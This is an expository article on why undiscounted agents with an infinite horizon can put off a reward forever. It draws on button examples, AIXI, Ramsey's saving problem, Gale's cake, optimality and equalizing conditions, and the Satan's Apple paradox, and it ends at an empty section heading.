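# Why undiscounted agents with an infinite horizon can put off a reward forever

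## Agents, rewards and infinite horizons

An undiscounted agent with an infinite horizon is an idealized decision-maker that counts rewards over an unlimited future and values a late reward as much as an early one. Mathematicians and artificial intelligence researchers use such agents to study the best behaviour over that future. In some situations the agent can find at every moment that waiting is at least as good as acting, so it waits forever and never collects a reward.

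A button is enough to produce the problem. The agent can press it once, at a time of its own choosing, and a press in cycle k (the k-th step of the agent's life) pays 1 − 1/k. In the first cycle a press is worth 0, in the second 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and in cycle 100 it is worth 0.99. Waiting from cycle k to cycle k + 1 raises the payment by

(1 − 1/(k+1)) − (1 − 1/k) = 1/(k(k+1)),

which is positive for every k. Whatever pressing time anyone proposes, the next one beats it. An agent that acts on this comparison in every cycle never presses, and never pressing pays 0. The payment rule is that of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), who took it as a warning about immortal agents.

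This is the improving button. The constant button gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses it. The agent neither gains nor loses by waiting, since pressing in cycle 1 is as good as pressing in cycle 1,000. The only bad choice is never to press. But if the agent checks in each cycle only whether it could still get the reward later, it will always find that it can. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a button of this kind to study what happens when each version of an agent relies on the next.

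### Policy, environment and value

Both button problems are simple cases of a general set-up that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes as a cycle. In cycle k the agent outputs an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, possibly at random, and cycle k + 1 begins. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. In the button problems there is nothing to observe and the only actions are press and wait, so a deterministic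 policy only specifies when to press, or that the agent never presses.

The set-up does not assume that situations recur or that the agent can undo its mistakes. The history grows with every cycle, so the agent never sees the same history twice.

The value of a policy in an environment is the reward the agent can expect from following it. There are several ways to add that reward up. Write r₁, r₂, r₃, … for the rewards and E for the expectation, that is, the average over whatever chance there is in the policy and the environment. If the agent has a lifetime m, the last cycle whose reward counts, the value is the expected total

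E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ].

An infinite horizon has no such last cycle. One can then let m grow and ask what the total tends to, or ask the same of the mean reward per cycle. The latter gives the limit average,

lim (m → ∞) of (1/m) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ],

if that limit exists. Or one can discount, which means multiplying each reward by a weight γₖ before adding:

E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …], where γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + … is finite.

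A discount is summable if its weights have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, γₖ = γᵏ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward in cycle 11 counts for about 35% of the same reward in cycle 1. Other weights also work. For example, 1/(k(k+1)) falls off much more slowly in the long run and still sums to 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed the sum of the weights. Leike adopts a discount because the undiscounted infinite sum may diverge.

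Hutter points out that changing the rewards of finitely many cycles does not change the limit average. A single reward of 1 adds only 1/m to the mean over m cycles, which vanishes as m grows, so an agent that maximizes the limit average has no reason ever to press either button. To carry the improving button over to averages, we must make it give a reward of 1 − 1/k in every cycle after a press in cycle k. The limit average is then 1 − 1/k for pressing in cycle k and 0 for never pressing, so a later press is always better and the agent can again put it off forever.

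### AIμ and AIXI

One of the two idealized agents that recur in the literature on this problem is AIμ, which knows its environment, written μ, and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward in it. The agent knows the right probabilities, but what will happen may still be uncertain. Hutter computes the agent's choice backwards from the end of its life, cycle m. After cycle m there is no more reward to collect, so the remaining value is 0. In cycle m the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. In cycle m − 1 it takes the action with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and the value just computed for cycle m, and so on back to the present. If actions and observations are finite in number, there are only finitely many ways to behave over m cycles, so one of them must be best. But the calculation needs a last cycle to start from. Hutter explains that he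 kept m finite mainly because the limit for growing m might not exist, and less because of computability.

AIXI does the same without knowing its environment. It replaces μ with a mixture of all computable environments, weighted toward simple ones. Only programs consistent with the agent's history count, and a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and AIXI serves as a theoretical ideal. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over the mixture, although another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The mixture does not determine how far ahead the agent should look, and Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

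### A ceiling that no policy reaches

The improving button offers payments of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The least upper bound, or supremum, of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. For these payments it is 1, because no payment exceeds 1 and any lower number is eventually exceeded. Every press after cycle 1,000, for instance, pays more than 0.999. A maximum is a least upper bound that belongs to the set. The constant button has a maximum of 1, but the improving button has no maximum because it never pays exactly 1.

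Work on universal agents usually defines the optimal value separately from an optimal policy. Leike defines the optimal value as the least upper bound of the values of all policies, and an optimal policy as one that attains it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same definitions. When rewards are bounded and discounted, the optimal value is always a definite number, but the definitions don't guarantee that any policy attains it.

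Kim and Lee also describe AIXI's behaviour one action at a time: in each cycle the agent takes the action after which the optimal value is highest. This rule is safe with the geometric discount they use, but it fails on the undiscounted improving button. In cycle k, pressing is worth 1 − 1/k, while the least upper bound of what the agent can still get after waiting is 1. Waiting therefore scores higher in every cycle, so the agent never presses and ends with 0. On the constant button both actions score 1, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting also ends with 0. Each comparison is arithmetically correct, but the score for waiting includes what the agent could earn by pressing later, and the rule prevents it from ever pressing.

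### Three different faults

Discussions of agents that wait forever often run together three faults, which call for different remedies.

If a policy's value is its limit average reward, that value may not exist. For example, rewards may come in runs, each twice as long as the one before: a single 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The mean reward is 1/3 after 3 cycles, 5/7 after 7, 1/3 again after 15, and 21/31 after 31. Hutter uses this sequence to show that in the long run the mean can keep swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, which leaves the limit average undefined. Using total reward instead can fail to separate a better policy from a worse one. A policy that earns 1 in every cycle and a policy that earns 2 in every cycle both have an infinite total, although the second is ahead at every finite lifetime.

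Every policy for the improving button has a well-defined value, but none attains the upper limit of 1. A press in cycle k falls short by 1/k, which can be as small as one likes (only 0.001 in cycle 1,000) but is never zero. An agent instructed to find the best policy therefore cannot do so, because no best policy exists.

The remaining problem arises in going from finite lifetimes to an infinite one. Suppose an agent with lifetime m faces the constant button and presses it in cycle m, which is optimal because it gives a reward of 1. In any fixed cycle, all agents with longer lifetimes wait, so as m grows their policies converge to always waiting. That policy has value 0 when the best value is 1, so the limit of these optimal policies is not optimal. This happens even though the constant button has many optimal policies, whereas the improving button has none.

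The example relies on breaking ties in favor of waiting, which may seem perverse because an agent with lifetime m could just as well have pressed in cycle 1. A small change removes the ties. In cycle 1 the agent chooses once and for all between the improving button and an annuity that gives a reward of 2/(k(k+1)) in each cycle k from the second onward. Up to lifetime m the annuity gives a total of 1 − 2/(m+1), while the button, pressed in cycle m, gives 1 − 1/m. The button's reward is larger for every m of at least 2, so every agent with such a lifetime strictly prefers the button and waits until its last cycle to press it. In the limit, the agent chooses the button and never presses it, for a total of 0. Over an infinite life the annuity gives exactly 1, which no press can match, so it is the single best choice, but every one of these finite-lifetime agents rejects it.

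Both buttons also have discontinuous utility functions, which will matter for the repairs. A utility function, which assigns a number to a whole infinite history, is continuous if sufficiently late events have only a small effect on it. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a cycle n such that any two histories that agree up to cycle n differ in utility by less than ε. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states the condition in terms of sufficiently late actions, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI to continuous utility functions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A sum of bounded rewards under a summable discount is continuous, because the weights beyond a late enough cycle add up to almost nothing. With either button, a history in which the agent presses in cycle k and a history in which it never presses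 agree for the first k − 1 cycles, but however large k is, their utilities differ by 1 on the constant button and by 1 − 1/k on the improving one.

### Waiting without a change of mind

Fallenstein and Soares named their version of the problem the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do their work later. The undiscounted agent also puts off acting forever, but without the change of plan that human procrastination commonly involves.

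*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Their plans are time-inconsistent because what they want for a given day depends on how far off it is. An artificial agent can have the same weakness. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next, in an environment where the reward for stopping rises with delay. At the first step, it plans to wait once and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it can get a larger reward by waiting one more step, so it waits again. It does this forever and receives nothing. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports that a working program that approximates AIμ also began to procrastinate under hyperbolic discounting, in which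 a reward's weight falls steeply at first and then more gently as the delay grows.

An undiscounted agent's earlier and later judgments do not conflict, because in every cycle it gives all future rewards a weight of 1. In cycle 1 it prefers pressing the improving button in cycle 501 to pressing it in cycle 500, and it still has that preference when cycle 500 arrives. Committing in advance, the usual remedy for human procrastination, therefore does not solve the problem. The agent would have to commit to pressing in a particular cycle, and whichever cycle it chose, it would already prefer the next one.

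## Decision problems with no best time to act, 1928–2004

Economists encountered this problem in the theory of saving, decades before anyone studied universal agents. A country that consumes less this year can invest more and consume more later. If later consumption counts as much as present consumption, it may always be worth saving a little longer. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, asked how much a nation should save in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed the practice on a weak imagination.

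Because Ramsey did not discount future enjoyment, he had to compare infinite totals. He assumed a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and looked for the plan that minimizes the total shortfall from Bliss over all time. If a plan approaches Bliss fast enough, its total shortfall is finite and can be compared with another plan's. A nation that saved forever and never enjoyed the proceeds would fall short by at least some fixed amount every year, so its total shortfall would be infinite. Ramsey's measure therefore penalizes endless postponement, but it works only if Bliss is within reach.

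### A cake to last forever

In 1967 the mathematician David Gale gave an example in which nothing like Bliss can be reached. Someone who will live forever owns one cake, which neither grows nor spoils, and decides each day how much of it to eat. Suppose eating an amount c in a day gives a utility of c/(1 + c). This function is concave, so each further bite that day adds less than the one before.

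With m days to live, the best plan is to eat 1/m of the cake each day. If the portions on two days differed, moving a little cake from the larger to the smaller would add more utility than it took away. The total is

m · (1/m)/(1 + 1/m) = m/(m + 1) = 1 − 1/(m + 1),

which is 0.9 for nine days and 0.999 for 999 days. But as m grows, the portion for any particular day shrinks to nothing. The limit of these plans is to eat nothing on any day, for a total of 0.

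No other infinite plan is best either. Equal positive portions on infinitely many days would add up to more than one cake, so any plan for eating some of the cake must have two days with different portions. Evening out those two days raises the total utility. The argument fails only for the plan of eating nothing, which is the worst plan. The m-day plan's total utility equals the improving button's reward in cycle m + 1. If utility were c, every plan that finished the cake would give a total of 1, however long it took, much as the constant button gives a reward of 1 at any time.

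Whether totals can rank the plans also depends on the shape of the utility function. If utility is √c instead of c/(1 + c), the m-day plan gives a total utility of √m, which grows without limit as m increases. Eating 1/(2t²) of the cake on day t then gives an infinite total. So do many other plans, although some of them have higher running totals than others from some date on. Ramsey's device does not help, because every plan leaves almost nothing for late days, and the daily shortfalls from the utility of eating the whole cake in a day add up to infinity.

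### The optimality equation

In the 1960s several mathematicians, including David Blackwell, Lester Dubins, Leonard Savage, Ralph Strauch and Donald Ornstein, worked out when such problems have solutions. They described a decision problem by its states. In state s the agent takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′, possibly at random. The state must contain everything that matters for the future. The constant button needs only two states, pressed and unpressed. The improving button's reward depends on the cycle, so it needs a separate state for each of the infinitely many cycles.

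Write V(s) for the optimal value from state s. It satisfies the optimality equation

V(s) = sup over a of ( r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] ),

where sup stands for the least upper bound. The value of a state is thus the best available sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the state that follows.

This kind of equation has only one bounded solution when the discount is summable and rewards are bounded, but it can have many without a discount. For the constant button, the equation is V = max(1, V), which 1, 7 and 1,000 all satisfy. An agent that wrongly believed the unpressed button was worth 7 could not detect the error from the equation, because waiting would leave it with a button it still believed was worth 7. Blackwell studied undiscounted problems with nonnegative rewards in 1967. According to Peerzada's summary of his results in *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024), the optimal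 value is the smallest nonnegative solution if the available actions are countable. For the button, this gives the correct value of 1.

Hutter's backward calculation for AIμ gives the best total reward that an agent with n cycles left can get. When rewards are nonnegative, these totals rise to the optimal value V as n grows. For the improving button, seen from cycle 1, the totals are the successive payments, whose limit is 1. The finite-lifetime totals therefore converge to the right value for an infinite lifetime, even where the corresponding policies converge to waiting forever.

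### Conserving and equalizing

An action is conserving if it leaves the best achievable value as high as before, counting any reward just received:

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] = V(s).

Other actions lose something, namely the difference between the two sides. Suppose an agent starts in state s₁, collects rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₙ and arrives in state sₙ₊₁. Adding up the equation over the first n cycles gives

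V(s₁) = E[r₁ + … + rₙ] + E[losses in the first n cycles] + E[V(sₙ₊₁)].

After n steps, the original value equals the sum of three terms: the rewards already collected, the losses from actions that did not conserve value, and the value still to be collected. If rewards are nonnegative, none of these terms can be negative. As n grows, the first term approaches the policy's actual value, so the policy is optimal exactly when the other two terms have a limit of zero. The policy must therefore take conserving actions in every situation it can reach, and it must be equalizing, which means that the value still to be collected shrinks to zero in the long run.

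The theorem requires a finite optimal value, because otherwise the sum would compare infinite quantities. If rewards can be both positive and negative, the expected totals must also converge. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) traces the theorem to Dubins and Savage's 1965 book on gambling and to later work by Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth. These authors call conserving policies "thrifty". *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) gives a version for an agent that must reach a target before dying out, in which a policy is optimal if and only if it is thrifty and equalizing.

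The optimal value of both buttons is 1, and the theorem accounts for where it goes.

| Policy | Collected | Lost | Never collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant button, press in cycle k | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant button, never press | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Improving button, press in cycle k | 1 − 1/k | 1/k | 0 |
| Improving button, never press | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On either button, an agent that waits forever never makes a losing move, because a value of 1 stays available. Its policy fails only because it is not equalizing, which is not visible in any single cycle. On the constant button, an agent can press at any time and satisfy both conditions, making no losing move and being equalizing. On the improving button, it cannot satisfy both, because it must press to collect anything and every press loses 1/k.

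Even without a deadline, an agent that chooses at random when to press will eventually press with probability 1. If it presses with probability 1/100 in each cycle, the probability that the button is still unpressed after n cycles is 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero. This policy is equalizing, and it is therefore optimal on the constant button. On the improving button, its expected payment is about 0.953, because the agent may press early and any press pays less than a later one would.

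*Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* analyses games in which every control strategy is equalizing. The second condition therefore always holds in these games, and any thrifty strategy is optimal. This isn't true of every problem, but an agent that chooses only by looking at the next step acts as if it were.

### Why costs are safer than rewards

In 1966, Strauch studied problems in which every reward is zero or negative. In these problems, a policy that takes only conserving actions is optimal. Such actions lose no value, so the optimal value at the start equals the rewards collected so far plus the optimal value still to come. Because no reward is positive, the value still to come is at most zero. The rewards collected are therefore at least the optimal value, and no policy can do better than that.

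An agent who postpones a reward forever loses it, but an agent who can pay a fine of 1 at any time, or never, does best by putting it off forever. Like the fine, Ramsey's shortfalls from Bliss are losses, and they accumulate while the nation waits.

There may still be no conserving action. Peerzada retells an example of Ornstein's in which the player picks a whole number n each time the system is in state a. With probability 1/n the player loses a dollar and the game ends. Otherwise the system passes through state b and returns to a at no cost. A player who picks the same n every time is certain to lose the dollar eventually. Picking 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000 and so on keeps the total probability of loss below 1/1,000, and larger numbers make it as small as one likes. The optimal value is 0, but every choice of n has an expected loss of 1/n of a dollar, so no policy attains it. This happens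 because the player has infinitely many actions to choose from. With finitely many actions in each state, one of them always attains the least upper bound in the optimality equation, and Strauch could then build an optimal policy by taking such an action in every state.

### Policies within ε of the best

If the optimal value is finite, then for any ε > 0 some policy comes within ε of it, even when no policy attains it. This is because the optimal value is the least upper bound of the values that policies achieve. Such a policy is called ε-optimal. For the improving button, pressing in cycle 1,000 is ε-optimal for ε = 0.001.

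Blackwell asked whether a stationary policy, which picks each action from the current state alone, could do as well. He found a decision problem with nonnegative rewards in which no stationary policy is nearly optimal from every starting state. The agent starts in one of the states p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on. In p(n) it can either cash in and receive 2ⁿ − 1 dollars, paid at a dollar a step, or gamble. If it gambles, it moves to p(n + 1) with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends with nothing.

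Gambling k times and then cashing in is worth

(2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ = 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ,

so the optimal value in p(n) is 2ⁿ. A stationary policy that never cashes in earns nothing. One that does must cash in at some particular p(n), and from there it earns a full dollar less than the optimal value. An agent that always gambles conserves value at every step, because half a chance of 2ⁿ⁺¹ is worth 2ⁿ. Yet after ten gambles it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being in the game, and it is certain to go broke eventually. The expected value still to be collected never falls, because it sits in ever larger prizes of ever smaller probability.

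Ornstein showed in 1969 that measuring closeness as a fraction of the optimal value removes the difficulty. If there are countably many states and the optimal value is finite in each, then for every ε some stationary policy earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of that value from every state. In Blackwell's example, an agent can gamble in the first nine states and cash in from p(10) onward. When it cashes in, it still gets a dollar less than the optimal value, but it earns at least 1,023/1,024 of that value wherever it starts.

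With uncountably many states, there may be no stationary policy that is close to optimal from every starting state. Peerzada describes a system, constructed by Ornstein, in which for any probability below 1, some policy reaches a goal with at least that probability from every state. Yet every stationary policy has some starting state from which its chance of reaching the goal is below one half.

### Finitely many states

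Blackwell had proved a much stronger result in 1962 for problems with finitely many states and actions. In any such problem, one stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. The problem has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and for each γ below 1 at least one of them is optimal. The discounted value of each policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ, so the ranking of the policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The policy at the top of that final ranking therefore remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

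If rewards are nonnegative, the discounted totals rise to the undiscounted ones as γ approaches 1, so Blackwell's policy is also optimal without a discount. With the constant button, that policy presses at once. The improving button has infinitely many states, and the best cycle in which to press it gets later without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single policy remains optimal.

But the theorem only guarantees that a good policy exists. The constant button has two states and two actions, and always waiting is still a stationary policy that uses only conserving actions, so a designer who picks any conserving policy may pick that one.

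In *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) study how much depends on the way a patient agent adds up its rewards. Their agent puts weights on sets of cycles, with a total weight of 1 and no weight on any single cycle. Long-run averages are one case. They report Abraham Neyman's 2023 theorem that Blackwell's policy is optimal for all such weights that respect the time value of money. This principle requires the agent to value one stream of rewards at least as highly as another if the first has at least as high a running total at every date.

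Flesch and colleagues show that without the principle, a problem with three states can have no optimal policy, even if the agent may randomize. At each odd cycle the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and 0 in the next cycle, or 0 now and 1 in the next. Half of the weight is spread evenly over the odd cycles. The other half lies entirely on the even cycles, and also entirely on the multiples of 4, of 8 and of every higher power of 2. An agent that takes the later reward once in every 2ⁿ cycles, so that it arrives at each multiple of 2ⁿ, scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The score therefore rises as these exceptions become rarer, provided they never stop. But as n grows, the first exception comes later and later, so the limiting policy always takes the early reward and scores only 1/2. The weights are contrived, and Flesch and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is delicate. Still, the example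 shows that finite states and actions do not by themselves prevent good policies from converging to a bad one.

### Countably many states

*Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) notes that when there are infinitely many states, an agent may have no optimal policy even if it only wants to reach a target. If an optimal policy exists, there is one that is deterministic and memoryless (stationary), and ε-optimal policies can also take that form.

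In *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020) studied goals that depend on which kinds of state the agent visits infinitely often. Optimal policies may not exist for these goals either, and those that do may need unlimited memory. In the hardest cases, the agent has to count the cycles and remember one more bit.

In *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (2022), an agent succeeds if, for any fixed amount, its running total of rewards falls that far below zero only finitely often. In one problem with infinitely many choices, a policy that uses the whole history succeeds with probability 1, but every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0, so no finite-memory policy is ε-optimal.

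Near-optimal policies also have their own defect under long-run averages. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) proves that such policies always exist in its setting, even when no policy attains the optimal value. It then describes an agent that chooses a payoff of 0 or 1 at every stage. The agent divides time into stretches, each vastly longer than all the earlier ones combined, and for each stretch picks 0 throughout with probability ε/2 and 1 otherwise. Its expected average is within ε of the best, but it is certain to pick 0 for infinitely many stretches, and by the end of each of these its actual average has dropped almost to 0.

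### Wine that never stops improving

Philosophers came to the problem from the theory of rational choice. In a 1983 article, John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, and Pollock asked when we should drink it (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). If the wine's quality has an upper limit, the bottle is an improving button.

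Peter Vallentyne's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Infinity in ethics* (2001), gives a numerical version of this problem. At each time n, an agent can either produce n units of value, after which no more value will ever arise, or postpone. An agent following a theory that requires it to do the best it can, or nearly the best, postpones every time, so no value is ever produced. The outcome is the same whether one agent lives forever or a new agent takes over at each step.

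Pollock came to think that searching for a best plan was a mistake. *Against Optimality* (2006) discusses an office robot that can deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering to the first uses fewer resources. Delivering to the second and then recharging the battery is worth more than delivering to the first alone, but less than delivering to the first and then recharging. Since almost any plan can be extended with another useful errand, almost none is optimal. Pollock argues that an agent should instead keep a master plan, which combines everything it currently intends to do. Pollock's *Publications* page (2013) describes the aim as finding good master plans and improving them as better ones come along.

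This is sensible advice for a robot with errands, but an agent that follows it may never drink the wine. Suppose the agent plans to open the bottle in year 10. Before then, it notices that year 11 would be better and changes its plan. If it always finds such an improvement in time, it never opens the bottle. An agent that gives up optimality as a goal can therefore still put off opening the bottle forever if it remains free to replace each good plan with a better one.

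### Satan's Apple

The best-known philosophical case appears in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), a draft of an article that *Mind* published in 2004. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She keeps whatever she takes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. Satan points out that she does better to take piece 1, whatever she does about the other pieces. The same holds for every other piece, so Eve takes them all and God expels her.

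Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the story. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2, the second is worth 1/4 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking only the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so ten pieces are worth about 0.999. Taking all of them is worth 1 − 10 = −9. As with the buttons, the values of the finite plans approach 1, but the plan they converge to is much worse than any of them.

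Arntzenius and colleagues think the answer is easy if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. She should take some large finite number of them. Satan's inference is valid when there are finitely many complete plans, because one of them must be best, and a best plan cannot leave out an option that would improve it. With infinitely many plans there may be no best one, so she cannot be rationally required to take every option that improves a plan.

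The harder version offers the pieces one by one, faster and faster, so that all the offers end within an hour. What Eve should do then depends largely on whether she can bind herself, meaning irrevocably commit to a plan. If she can, she may commit to taking the first million pieces and no others. If she cannot, what she should do depends on how she expects one choice to influence the next. If she believes that taking piece 1 will lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it will lead her to refuse them all, she ought to refuse it. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take each piece, and so to get herself expelled. They blame her inability to bind herself and find no fault with her reasoning.

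To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each in charge of one piece and concerned only for her. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do. Whatever the others do, Eve is better off with piece 37, so he recommends taking it. Every other advisor recommends taking his own piece for the same reason. The binding also has to be extremely reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to them that if Eve had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

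### Does the waiting agent make a mistake?

The claim that an agent can lose everything without an irrational step is plausible for the apple because taking a piece is better whatever Eve does later. With the buttons, however, waiting is better than pressing only if the agent will press later. An agent that knows it will wait forever should press the improving button in cycle 2 and take 1/2 instead of 0. If it waits because it could press later, it makes the mistake that Arntzenius and colleagues find in a simpler story. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for each extra day he first spends in Hell. The man accepts every offer and stays in Hell for eternity because he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

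Correct predictions expose the endless waiter's error, but the improving button still has no solution. Suppose the agent cannot bind itself and in each cycle knows what it would do in every later one. From cycle 2 on, it should press exactly when it would not press in any later cycle. No pattern of behaviour fits this rule. If it would never press, it should press now. If it would press in cycle k, it must wait in every later cycle, including k + 1. But since it would also wait in every cycle after k + 1, it should press in k + 1. Randomizing leads to the same contradiction.

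Bacon (2011) describes a puzzle of this kind in *A paradox for supertask decision makers*. It is based on Stephen Yablo's paradox about an infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are false. In Bacon's cases, an agent can respond rationally to any one choice but not to all of them, even though the choices are independent. The constant button is easier because an agent that would press whenever it got the chance makes no mistake in any cycle, while one that knowingly waits forever makes a mistake in every cycle.

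The closest example of an agent that loses a prize through ties alone is Fred, from a footnote by Arntzenius and colleagues. He must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" on infinitely many of them. No single answer affects the result, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and wins nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues would call him irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but did not. They reason that people face decisions one at a time, and that a standard for whole sequences of decisions would not move anyone to act. The mathematics of the 1960s has such a standard, since only a whole policy can be equalizing. That standard supports judging Fred's policy bad, but it doesn't settle whether he was irrational on any occasion.

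Meacham objects to excusing decision theory on the grounds that its victims cannot bind themselves. This excuse would protect a theory from any embarrassing result that arises only for such agents, and he argues that it shares the weaknesses of an earlier defence, which appealed to options chosen at random. He also notes that binding can mean either having an extra option, such as a device that carries out a chosen plan, or having willpower. Only the extra option would help Eve if she follows standard decision theory at every step, because even with willpower she would take the next piece when it comes, whatever she had planned. For a designer of artificial agents, this distinction matters more than the dispute over blame, because a stored intention is not enough if the agent will re-evaluate it. The agent needs a mechanism that removes the later decision.

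### Settling for good enough

Satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough, seems the natural response when no option is best. Meacham adopts such a rule for his paper. An agent must choose a best act if there is one. If there is none, it may choose any act whose value is within a tiny fixed distance of the least upper bound, or, if there is no upper bound, any act whose value is above some very high threshold. With a permitted distance of 0.001, an agent deciding when to press the improving button could choose any cycle from 1,000 onward.

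The rule does not help Eve when she is offered the pieces one at a time. Each time, she has two options, and taking the piece is the better one, so the clause for cases with no best act never applies.

Vallentyne also finds that a satisficer can postpone forever without one impermissible act. Suppose n units of value are satisfactory. Producing them at time n is then permissible, but so is postponing, because even more can be produced later. The satisficer may stop at some point but is never obliged to. Vallentyne proposes applying the standard to whole strategies, which he thinks is probably the only remedy. Never producing anything is a strategy worth 0, so it is not permissible. This solves the puzzle, but it makes an act right or wrong according to the rule it follows, when one might have thought that this depended on the act's own consequences.

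An agent that chose a satisfactory strategy of pressing in cycle 1,000 can reconsider when that cycle arrives, and pressing in cycle 2,000 is then also good enough. If it evaluates strategies afresh each time and may pick any satisfactory one, it can keep switching forever. An agent that satisfices over whole strategies therefore still needs to be bound to its choice in some way, or to follow a rule against reconsidering a choice that was good enough when the agent made it.

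## Universal agents with unlimited lifetime, 2000–2007

Marcus Hutter encountered the problem of endless postponement while trying to remove AIXI's last important free parameter, the lifetime m. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the report in which he introduced AIXI, describes a way to do without m and an environment in which that method fails. Hutter used the same environment in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which he dated 2003 and published in 2007, presenting it as a story about work and holidays under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy".

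### Why AIXI has a lifetime

If the designer knows how long the agent will run, setting m to that number gives the right behaviour. Hutter thought designers usually don't know this, because how long people keep a system running depends on how good its results are.

He considered two substitutes. Weights that fade over time remove the last cycle, but they introduce a time scale that the designer again has to choose. Alternatively, the agent could look ahead about as far as it has already lived, much as people seldom plan for more years than they have lived. He thought this might serve every practical need, but he was uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the start, which an infinite lifetime would not require.

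Some environments gave reason to expect the change to be harmless. Suppose an agent plays an endless series of chess games, each in its own slot of 300 cycles, and no game affects any other. An agent that looks 300 cycles ahead always sees to the end of the current game. Looking further does not change its move, because that move has no effect on later games. In environments made of independent episodes like these, the best action stops depending on m once m is large enough, and Hutter hoped that something similar would hold more widely.

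### An action for an infinite lifetime

Given the history up to cycle k, AIXI picks an action in that cycle for each lifetime m. Hutter proposed keeping the actions that AIXI goes on picking however large m becomes.

Let A(m) be the set of all actions that AIXI picks for at least one lifetime of m or more. Raising m can remove actions from this set but cannot add any, and the set is never empty. If the agent has finitely many actions, the set eventually stops shrinking. The remaining actions are optimal for arbitrarily large m, and the agent with an infinite lifetime takes one of them. If AIXI went left for every even lifetime and right for every odd one, both actions would remain, and the agent could take whichever comes first in alphabetical order.

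The method works even when the values have no finite limit, because each comparison involves only finite totals. For example, an agent that can earn either 1 or 2 in every cycle chooses 2, because 2m is more than m for any number of cycles m.

However, the agent chooses each action separately. Each action is optimal for some lifetime, but there may be no lifetime for which the whole sequence is optimal. With the improving button, waiting is the only action that stays optimal for arbitrarily large lifetimes m, so the agent waits in every cycle. If it instead had to name the pressing cycle in advance, the best choice for lifetime m would be cycle m. No cycle stays optimal once m exceeds it, so the method would give no answer. Splitting the decision into single steps with two actions each guarantees an answer, but that answer is never to press.

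With the constant button, the agent has to break a tie between pressing and waiting. Hutter suggests taking the action whose label comes first, so the result depends on how the designer happened to name the actions. An agent with an infinite lifetime never presses and gets 0 if waiting comes first, but presses at once and gets 1 if pressing does.

### Work and holiday

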